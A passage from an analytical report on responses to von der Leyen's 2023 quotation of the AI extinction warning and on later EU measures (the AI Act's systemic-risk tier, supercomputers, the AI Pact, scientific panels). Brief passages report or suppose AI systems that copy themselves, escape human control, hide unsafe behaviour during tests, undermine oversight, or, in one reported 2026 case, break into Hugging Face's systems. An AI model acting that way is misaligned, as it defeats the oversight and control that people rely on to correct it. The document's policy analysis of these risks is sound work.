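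MEPs spoke of survival in connection with dangers other than AI. Philippe Lamberts, for the Greens, called respect for the planet's limits "a question of survival". Jörg Meuthen, a German member outside the groups, described the cost of living, the departure of companies and illegal migration as existential problems. In her first reply, von der Leyen spoke of the three grandchildren born since she took office, wondered whether they would know four seasons, and called the Green Deal "paramount for our survival". The reply's other two subjects were the rule of law and defence.

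Von der Leyen returned to AI only in her closing remarks. She said Europe would deal with an uncertain world, whether the problem was the Russian war, climate change or "how to keep AI human centric". That phrase used the vocabulary of the AI Act and was much milder than the extinction warning she had quoted that morning. She put AI beside war and climate change in both speeches, but the danger in the second was that AI might serve people badly.

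José Manuel Albares, the Spanish foreign minister, spoke for the Council. He said that von der Leyen's main points matched the Spanish presidency's priorities. He named several laws he hoped to finish, including a reform of the electricity market and the Net-Zero Industry Act, but not the AI Act, although Spain was then leading the negotiations on it for the member states.

Another 14 members filed written statements, none of which mentioned AI. Five Spanish Socialists submitted the same text, on housing, pay and poverty. Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for the digital single market until 2019, wrote about vaccines, Ukraine and energy. Carlos Zorrinho, a Portuguese Socialist, came closest, praising a digital transition centred on people and their safety.

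Members' silence on the warning does not show whether they accepted or rejected it. Speaking time was short, and the President cut off at least three speakers. With elections nine months away, members spoke about inflation, migration, farming and the accession of Romania and Bulgaria to the Schengen border-free area. Von der Leyen had also attached no law, budget or deadline to the risk of extinction, so members had no proposal to support or oppose. At least four pressed her on animal welfare, where they could hold her to a promise of legislation that the Commission seemed about to drop.

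Reporters in Strasbourg also passed over the quotation. Only one of the dozens of entries in Euractiv's liveblog, *SOTEU* (2023), was about AI, and it covered the AI Act and the dates of the next trilogues. Brussels Signal's *State of Disunion* (2023) reported that Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, was knitting while von der Leyen praised the EU's record on AI regulation, and that the energy in the room had dropped after the first half of the speech. The benches of the two groups furthest to the right were empty. The MEPs whose views Zsiros (2023) collected for Euronews in *Mixed response from MEPs after State of the EU speech* talked about China, migration, social policy, enlargement and the rule of law.

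### Officials and industry

Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, said access to the supercomputers would cut the time start-ups needed to train new models "from months or years to days or weeks", according to Mangin in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. He added that it would help them develop AI responsibly and in line with European values. Breton had spent the summer promising start-ups legal certainty, and the plan suited that message.

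Two trade associations thought von der Leyen had been too pessimistic about AI. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, liked nearly everything else in the speech, including the cut in reporting obligations and the choice of Mario Draghi to write the competitiveness report. Her only complaint was about the pessimism, because she saw AI as the solution to the climate crisis, a defence in cyberspace and a main driver of competitiveness. Oliver Süme, who chaired the board of the German internet industry association eco (2023), said von der Leyen had "focused too excessively" on potential dangers, which he considered a fundamental problem of European digital policy. He said Europe already lagged behind in developing AI and needed cheaper electricity for data centres and what he called realistic climate targets.

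The complaint was a little unfair to von der Leyen, who had told members that AI would boost productivity and had offered start-ups public computing power. But listeners remember a warning about extinction better than a sentence about productivity, and an association that wanted investors and politicians to see AI as an opportunity had reason to dislike the warning. Neither association mentioned the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk or argued that they were mistaken.

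Both also supported part of von der Leyen's proposals. DIGITALEUROPE backed international alignment of the rules, and eco wanted the EU institutions to finish their pending digital laws, which would include the AI Act, before the elections. They disagreed with her about how to describe AI, but that disagreement was compatible with a quick agreement on the law if it left enough room for innovation.

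The European Trade Union Confederation welcomed the planned summit of employers and unions, Euractiv reported, but said von der Leyen had offered nothing to workers struggling with the cost of living or afraid of losing their jobs.

### Surveillance and regulatory capture

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP and digital rights campaigner, said in a press release the same day that von der Leyen had not understood the digital age. He did not mention extinction. He criticised the AI passage because she wanted technology companies on her proposed panel of experts, which would let them help shape Europe's future in AI. He thought this was typical of a Commission that had endorsed "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from personal data, through the Digital Services Act.

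Breyer was also concerned about state power. He accused the Commission of using its AI Act proposal to allow biometric mass surveillance, the use of cameras and software to identify people in public places by their faces or bodies. The proposal banned live identification by the police in principle but allowed exceptions, which negotiators had yet to settle. He also attacked a separate plan to scan private messages for evidence of child abuse, which opponents called chat control.

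Critics like Breyer thought the dangers of AI came from governments and companies that used it on people. In the AI passage of her speech, von der Leyen mentioned "real threats" and quoted a warning about extinction, but she did not mention discrimination, facial recognition or the monitoring of workers. In June her vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, had put discrimination ahead of extinction. Von der Leyen did mention disinformation and threats to privacy, but as problems of the internet that Europe had already addressed.

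Daniela Tafani, a political philosopher at the University of Pisa, alleged industry influence outright, calling the AI passage a textbook case of regulatory capture in a post to the mailing list of the Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin. The post, *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, contained only that sentence and the text of the passage.

Von der Leyen's speech partly supports the charge that warnings of extinction serve the AI industry. She repeated a warning signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, proposed including companies on the panel that would assess the risk, and praised companies' voluntary commitments. An editorial in *Nature* had already argued in June 2023 that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

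The mechanism the editorial describes does not fit the speech very well, because von der Leyen used the warning to press for the adoption of a binding law that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were all trying to narrow. No rule changed in the industry's favour on 13 September either. Tafani's charge is more convincing as a claim about who gets to define the problem. Once a President accepts that the main danger is a future machine that only its makers fully understand, the makers become natural advisers, and people with experience of faulty welfare software or police databases seem less relevant. Breyer's complaint about the panel was a concrete example.

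### Those who welcomed the quotation

Groups that shared the signatories' fear, such as the Campaign for AI Safety, gained recognition from the speech. People who worried about extinction had complained for years that politicians treated the subject as science fiction, and now the head of the EU's executive had read their warning to the European Parliament as something to act on.

The philosopher Huw Price observed in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the question of existential risk from AI had recently been on "some surprising tables", including those of the White House and 10 Downing Street, and on the President's lectern in the European Parliament. Price had a stake in the matter as a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He also defended the attention against critics, and his defence is the most developed answer to those who thought von der Leyen should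 have talked about something else.

### The charge of longtermism

The most detailed criticism from Brussels came on 16 January 2024, four months after the speech, when the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank, published a commentary on the influence of longtermism. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* cited von der Leyen's speech as a sign that fear of a rogue superintelligence was reaching decision makers, along with Britain's AI Safety Summit and the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. The commentary expressed relief that the risk of extinction was not carried over from the speech into the AI Act, on which negotiators had reached a provisional agreement a few weeks earlier.

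The argument starts from how officials usually judge a policy. They compare it with what would happen without it and estimate the costs and benefits of each course over time. They discount future effects, giving them less weight than the same effects today, partly because money has other uses in the meantime and partly, according to CEPS, because a future effect may never happen.

On this account, longtermists want a discount rate of zero, so that a person living in a thousand years counts as much as one living now. Because far more people may live in the future than are alive today, their interests would outweigh ours in almost any calculation. The worst thing that could happen to them is never to exist. A policymaker who accepted this would have to put preventing extinction above everything else.

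CEPS saw two mistakes in the conclusion. First, it argued, longtermists who concentrate on superintelligence overlook other threats to humanity, such as climate change, pandemics and conflicts driven by disinformation, as well as the help AI could give against them by cutting emissions or tracking disease. Second, they have no way to weigh goals against one another because they always put survival first. CEPS noted that future people will also need education, work, health and functioning ecosystems, and that halting AI development might deprive both them and people today of some of these.

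Discounting reduces the weight of distant harms more than that of near ones. A harm H that occurs in t years has a present value of H / (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. At a rate of 3 per cent, a harm 20 years away keeps about 55 per cent of its full weight, and a harm 100 years away keeps about 5 per cent. A harm 500 years away keeps less than one two-millionth, so an official who discounts can ignore it.

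Many of the people who signed the Statement feared that AI could cause extinction within decades. If there were a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill all eight billion people alive in 20 years' time, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, or about 44 million after discounting at 3 per cent a year. Even without counting future generations, that would justify a large effort at prevention. CEPS's objection therefore works against longtermists who worry about the very far future, but someone who thinks the danger is near can accept ordinary discounting and still agree with the sentence von der Leyen quoted.

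CEPS also treated the uncertainty of a future harm as a reason to discount it. An analyst can account for uncertainty separately by multiplying the harm by its probability, as in the example above. A longtermist who gives future people full weight still has to multiply by that probability. The disagreement is then about whether the probability is 1 per cent or one in a billion, and choosing a discount rate cannot settle that.

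The commentary's description of its opponents does not fit the speech well. The signatories had placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so they were not asking anyone to forget other catastrophes. Von der Leyen devoted far more of her address to the climate than to AI, and she did not propose to stop AI development. CEPS also wrote that longtermists want the opposite of an AI Act with concrete rules, but the Future of Life Institute, the group in Brussels that best fitted the longtermist label, had spent two years trying to strengthen the Act.

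CEPS made a stronger argument when it insisted on trade-offs. Von der Leyen called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without saying what should receive less attention, or how she would judge whether a measure to reduce that risk was worth its cost. An impact assessment would have forced the Commission to state how likely extinction was, when it might happen and what should be done about it.

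### Big bang, low bar

Price replied to the critics in a Royal Society journal in May 2024, arguing against the *Nature* editorial, which had called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". His argument is also relevant to CEPS's question of how to weigh an uncertain catastrophe.

Price's principle is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example comes from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

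Price suggested commercial aviation as a comparison for AI. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight. Passengers accept that risk, and the worst accident kills a few hundred people. Price offered this figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk society should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.

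This puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside. Price compared the reasoning to that of emergency doctors, who send many healthy people for heart tests because missing one heart attack is so much worse than ordering a needless test. On this view, even a critic who is 95 per cent sure that AI will not cause extinction should take the risk seriously. Price did not say whether the danger was real, and he acknowledged that leading scientists disagreed.

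Price discussed the objection known as Pascal's mugging: if a tiny probability of an enormous loss is enough to warrant attention, anyone can get attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible story. He answered that the probabilities experts give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. His answer therefore depends largely on how well researchers can forecast an event without precedent. Price conceded that such estimates are rough, but replied that decision makers never have anything better for a new technology and that doing nothing is also a decision.

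Price also advised decision makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the motive affects their credibility. Motive plainly might affect the credibility of the company heads among the signatories, since they had products to sell and regulators to win over. It is much less of a problem for the academics.

If Price is right, von der Leyen had good reason to raise the subject, even if she thought extinction very unlikely. His principle also implies that a risk worth taking seriously should be investigated. Her proposed scientific panel would do that, but offering supercomputers to start-ups would not unless someone checked what the start-ups trained.

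Price answered the charge of distraction by asking why governments should not deal with both short-term and long-term risks. He argued that today's decisions about AI limit what is possible later, so the same institutions will have to handle both. He considered the quarrel between the two camps itself a wholly unnecessary distraction. He admitted that time and money are finite, but thought this was a reason not to split the work between separate groups of specialists.

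### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics had said since May 2023 that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested this claim. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cites the Statement on AI Risk as a prominent expression of the view that AI poses an existential risk.

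They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the result.

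In February participants rated AI's capability to cause existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. In May the researchers instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. If the distraction claim were true, people who had read about extinction would rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The researchers registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a favourable one afterwards. With that many tests, three or four would probably reach the usual threshold of significance by chance, so they also calculated adjusted figures.

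The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
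| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After the adjustment, only the February increase of 0.18 is clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. The only result that supports the claim, a fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the significance threshold (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in a larger sample in June. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms from AI as more likely than an existential catastrophe, and AI as more capable of causing them.

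In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. People worried about extinction welcomed this conclusion. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people concerned about AI risk, argued that people who become more worried about one danger of AI tend to worry more about others. It objected to Hoes calling the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", but took the phrase as a sign that any bias she had ran against her result.

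The experiments have limits as evidence about the speech. Five headlines in a survey are much less exposure than years of news coverage. The participants were American and British, and none of them took part as lawmakers. They also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could become more worried about every risk at once, whereas ministers have to divide limited time between issues such as extinction and facial recognition.

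The extinction message may also be a poor way to reach the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Threats to jobs and to children worked best. If people respond so weakly to the subject, it is unlikely to distract them from other worries. The result also suggests that von der Leyen, speaking 300 days before an election, could have chosen a danger that would persuade voters more. The quotation was better suited to governments and companies, which she wanted to bring into a global framework.

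Critics of the speech were mostly worried about institutions rather than individuals. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against the idea that warnings about the future distract individuals, but leaves open whether such warnings affect which subjects governments take up, what they fund and whom they consult. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

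Von der Leyen's AI passage is a small example of what the critics describe. She used her short slot on the dangers of AI to warn of extinction and did not mention discrimination or surveillance, though that would have taken only ten seconds. Evidence from the rest of the autumn supports the critics less. MEPs ignored the quotation and went on asking about the AI Act, and the negotiators kept discussing police exceptions and the list of banned uses. CEPS, which thought fear of superintelligence was harming policy elsewhere, judged in January that it had not swayed the EU's regulators.

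## What became of the measures announced in the speech

Von der Leyen followed the extinction warning with proposals for a law, computing power, voluntary promises and a scientific panel. All four had been started or suggested before 13 September 2023, and all had produced some result by December 2026. Her call for minimum global standards never became a separate project, though a G7 code of conduct came close. It is harder to tell whether the warning contributed, because officials rarely cited extinction as a reason for their actions.

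### The AI Act: from foundation models to systemic risk

When von der Leyen asked for quick adoption, Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI but disagreed about how. According to a Council paper, the governments wanted a new Article 4b for general-purpose systems that might later be used in a high-risk product, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements afterwards. Parliament's Article 28b instead placed duties on the makers of foundation models. Neither side had proposed a separate category for the few most powerful models, the ones people worried about extinction mostly have in mind.

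The negotiators began working on such a category in the autumn, with stricter duties for more powerful models. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), written in October, Google cautioned against overlapping layers of strict obligations and doubted that the proposed thresholds measured risk well. It wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for general-purpose systems used at large scale.

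In November France, backed by Germany and Italy, turned against any regulation of foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, attributed this to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies. The governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, summed it up as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under their plan, a developer that broke its code would face sanctions only after systematic breaches and a study of what had gone wrong. A Parliament official called this "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

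On 1 November the same three governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, which said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were evidently willing to acknowledge the danger without accepting binding rules on the companies that might create it.

The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis, credits the Commission and the Spanish presidency with guiding the final agreement. Ten weeks after its President's warning, the Commission was defending binding duties for the most powerful models against the EU's three largest member states. The speech may have strengthened its resolve, but the Commission also needed Parliament's agreement, and Parliament would not accept self-regulation.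 Neither von der Leyen nor her officials appear to have cited extinction in public during the dispute.

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Von der Leyen praised the agreement for focusing regulation on "identifiable risks", a phrase that fits a biased recruitment system much better than human extinction.

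### How the systemic-risk tier works

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document how it trained and tested the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole can spread through the many products built on the model.

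Lawmakers needed to identify such models before anyone knew what harm they might do, and they chose to do it by the amount of computation used in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) quotes the rule that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the training time in seconds. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second reaches 10^25 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

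A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can change the threshold too, and may need to, since *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicts that it will lose its usefulness as developers make smaller models more capable.

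The negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The same analysis traces the idea of regulating by computation to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and to a July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 as a level at which a model might have dangerous capabilities. Several of that paper's contributors worked for AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they were concerned with severe threats to public safety. The Act therefore owes something on this point to people who shared the signatories' worries. But they published their proposal two months before von der Leyen spoke, so it could have reached Brussels without her speech.

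The tier partly closes the gap between the Commission's 2021 proposal and the extinction warning, because its rules apply to a model based on what it can do, whatever its intended use, and cover the whole model rather than one product. Their structure resembles that of the Digital Services Act, which gives all platforms some duties and the largest ones more. Von der Leyen had held up that law as an example for AI, but the negotiators could have borrowed from it without her suggestion.

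### Loss of control, but not extinction

The word "extinction" appears nowhere in the AI Act. The closest passage is Recital 110, part of the preamble, which guides the interpretation of the law but creates no duties. It lists risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last of these means that an AI system might pursue something other than what people want and that they might be unable to stop it. Bengio had described much the same danger in May 2023.

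The lawmakers attributed this list to "international approaches". The phrase about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration. The entries on self-copying models, on control of physical systems and on a chain reaction that could affect a whole city match the G7's code of conduct of 30 October 2023 almost word for word. Several of the G7 entries follow promises that seven American companies had made at the White House in July.

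Von der Leyen mentioned both the G7 process and the companies' promises in her speech, so the part of the Act closest to her warning comes from initiatives she praised. It reached the law through diplomatic texts, however, not through the Statement. This history gives some support to critics who feared that companies would define the problem, because a list first drawn up by the White House and AI developers ended up in European law. Before then, other governments had added threats to democratic values and human rights to the list.

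The largest harm the recital describes is a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, found that existing rules deal piecemeal with risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and do not treat AI as an existential threat. CEPS had welcomed the same omission in January 2024. The omission may matter less than either side thought, because the recital's list is open-ended and systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole. A regulator who believed that a model might escape human control and kill everyone could intervene under existing law.

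Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, to show developers how they could comply with the Act. Bengio, who had signed the Statement, chaired one of the working groups on the most capable models. Under the safety chapter, a developer should decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that standard, add safeguards, and report its reasoning to the AI Office. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer should hold the model back or withdraw it.

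Four risks require this treatment in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Extinction is not on the list, but someone who feared it would have asked for much the same tests.

The four systemic risks do not include risks to fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a significant gap, since large-scale discrimination or the systematic production of false information could do comparable damage. Developers should still consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to conclude that there is nothing to examine. The paper also objects to linking systemic risk to the most advanced models, because a widely used smaller model can also harm a whole society.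 Both objections resemble critics' earlier charge that von der Leyen's speech was a distraction.

### Enforcement by late 2026

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The law entered into force on 1 August that year, and the rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not punish breaches. Instead, according to the Commission, the AI Office collected information and held compliance talks with developers, most of whom had signed the Code, although Meta refused.

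The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, almost three years after von der Leyen urged Parliament and the Council to turn quickly to implementation. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect.

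*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists loss of control among the dangers the rules address and refers to recent public concern about "AI acting outside human control". Weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considered the remark unusually blunt for Brussels (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

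In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covers these questions and an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and two other groups. The groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model by early December.

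In May 2026 negotiators postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which address everyday harms and had been due that August. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for education, employment, law enforcement and border control, and from August 2028 to those built into products, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that the deal left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged.

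By late 2026, the EU was questioning companies about loss of control but could not yet enforce its requirements for exam software. Critics of the extinction warning had feared this order of priorities. The warning probably did not cause that order, since the negotiators were responding to a deadline that companies and regulators were not ready to meet. The Commission was also still addressing present harms, and had begun to enforce the bans on social scoring and harmful manipulation.

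### Supercomputers and the AI Factories

Before the speech, the EU was already buying supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership with member states and industry. Scientists were the main users. Start-ups could apply for time, but the machines and support staff were not set up for their needs.

The Commission first acted on von der Leyen's promise in November 2023 by opening a competition called the Large AI Grand Challenge. The four winners, announced in June 2024, shared €1 million and eight million hours of computing time. Also that June, the Council changed the EuroHPC regulation to let the EuroHPC undertaking buy supercomputers built for AI and set up "AI Factories", centres that combine such a machine with data, training and technical help for start-ups and researchers.

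EuroHPC selected 19 of them in three rounds. The sums combine EU and national money.

| Selected | Countries hosting the sites | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain, Sweden | €1.5 billion |
| March 2025 | Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland, Slovenia | About €485 million |
| October 2025 | Czechia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain | More than €500 million |

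The EU has kept von der Leyen's promise to open its supercomputers to AI start-ups more fully than any other in the speech. This promise also has the clearest documented link to the speech. In 2024, the Commission and the Council both cited her offer, but neither connected the supercomputers to the extinction warning.

The AI Factories add little to the danger of extinction for now. At the speed assumed above, a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold after about seven million chip-hours. If the winners of the Grand Challenge had shared the prize equally, each would have had about two million hours, mostly on slower chips. But in February 2025 von der Leyen announced €20 billion for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these could reach the threshold in three days, so the EU may eventually help to train models that its own AI Office has to supervise.

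Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, places the investment within a wider turn from regulation towards innovation. The Commission had by then shelved a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Csernatoni links the turn partly to Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. Von der Leyen's announcement of that report arguably affected later AI policy more than her quotation of the warning did. The public money was small compared with private investment. Venture capitalists put $68 billion into AI in the United States in 2023 and $8 billion in the EU, according to Draghi's report.

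### The AI Pact and the G7 code

The two voluntary schemes behind von der Leyen's third measure, the Hiroshima Process and the AI Pact, both slightly predate the Statement on AI Risk. The statement may have made voluntary promises seem more urgent, but it cannot have led to either scheme.

In November 2023 the Commission invited companies to express interest in the Pact, and more than 550 organisations did so. Over 100 of them signed pledges on 25 September 2024, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Apple and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to adopt a strategy for managing AI, identify systems that the Act was likely to class as high-risk, and teach their staff about the technology. Some also made optional promises, for example on human oversight and labelling AI-generated content.

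The companies signed the Pact eight weeks after the Act came into force, later than von der Leyen had wanted, though most of the law's duties had not yet taken effect. The three core pledges prepare a company for paperwork it would have to do anyway. A developer could honour all of them without asking whether its most powerful model might escape control, so the Pact was of little use against the extinction risk she had cited.

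The G7 code, published on 30 October 2023, was much closer to the subject of extinction risk. Its 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced AI include testing their systems before and after release, with outside help, publishing what the systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting their models from theft, and funding safety research. The governments asked developers to pay particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models and the other risks that later appeared in Recital 110. Von der Leyen called on developers to sign the code as soon as possible.

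Developers faced no penalty for ignoring the code, and at first nobody checked what they did. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a system for companies to report their compliance. Twenty organisations had published reports by that spring. The code and its reporting system resemble the "minimum global standards" von der Leyen had requested, but only the G7 negotiated the code, and companies still assessed their own compliance.

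Within days of the speech, Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #128* (2023) said that the EU's global ambitions might be premature because many governments did not want binding rules. It noted that Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, preferred a softer approach. The prediction was right about the G7 code, which was voluntary. But the EU then included the G7's list of risks in a binding law, and developers' duties under that law came to matter more than their promises under the code.

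The American companies' promises to the White House also contributed to the code, so von der Leyen was right that a voluntary agreement could lead to something stronger. In the case of the Pact, however, critics were right that such promises were a substitute for regulation.

### An IPCC for AI

The idea of an international scientific panel on AI dated back to at least 2018. That November, French President Emmanuel Macron told the Internet Governance Forum in Paris that he intended to create an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. According to Digital Watch, he wanted it to work with civil society, leading scientists and "all the innovators here today", so von der Leyen's wish to include technology companies also had a precedent. A month later, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of The Future Society, argued for an intergovernmental panel in an essay for the United Nations University.

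France and Canada took the project forward as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. It was a forum in which governments and experts cooperated on AI policy, and it never acquired the IPCC's role of stating what scientists know. Digital Watch attributed the revival of the original idea in 2023 to the surge of interest in and concern about generative AI.

Other politicians also cited the extinction warning that autumn. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the Statement at the UN General Assembly later in September, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* records. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, quoted it in a speech on 26 October, adding that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. In the same speech he proposed an international expert panel, inspired by the IPCC, to report on the state of AI science, and a panel followed.

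Nobody has published evidence that von der Leyen's speech influenced the proposal. She had made the same connection six weeks earlier, and Sunak may have noticed, but the UK government had announced its summit in June and had its own advisers on extinction risk.

Von der Leyen and Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, attended the summit at Bletchley Park. In her speech there on 2 November, von der Leyen asked for an independent scientific community with the resources to evaluate the risks of AI and the freedom to call them out. She also wanted safety standards accepted worldwide, a procedure for reporting serious incidents, and an international alert system. She stressed the scientists' independence but did not say she had dropped the idea of company seats, which Breyer had criticised.

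#### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report* and chose Bengio to lead it. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition on 29 January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. An advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD commented on drafts, but Bengio and his colleagues decided what to write. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major assessment line by line.

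The report's mandate was narrower than the one von der Leyen described. Bengio's team focused on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce those risks, rather than on its benefits. Companies could comment on drafts but were not among the decision makers. The team worked faster than the IPCC and added an update in October 2025 on advances in AI reasoning.

This result also did most to address the question the Statement had left open. The experts examined misuse, malfunctions and broader effects on society, including the possibility that future systems might hide unsafe behaviour during tests or undermine human oversight. They disagreed widely about how likely people were to lose control of AI. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Von der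 Leyen had alluded to this problem when she spoke of a narrowing window.

The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, before a summit in New Delhi. The United States withheld its support, which weakened any claim that the report stated a scientific consensus that all governments accepted.

#### The UN panel

The UN created a body closer to the one von der Leyen had proposed. Member states agreed in September 2024 to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly defined its mandate on 26 August 2025. Each year, its 40 members are to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without telling governments what to do. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

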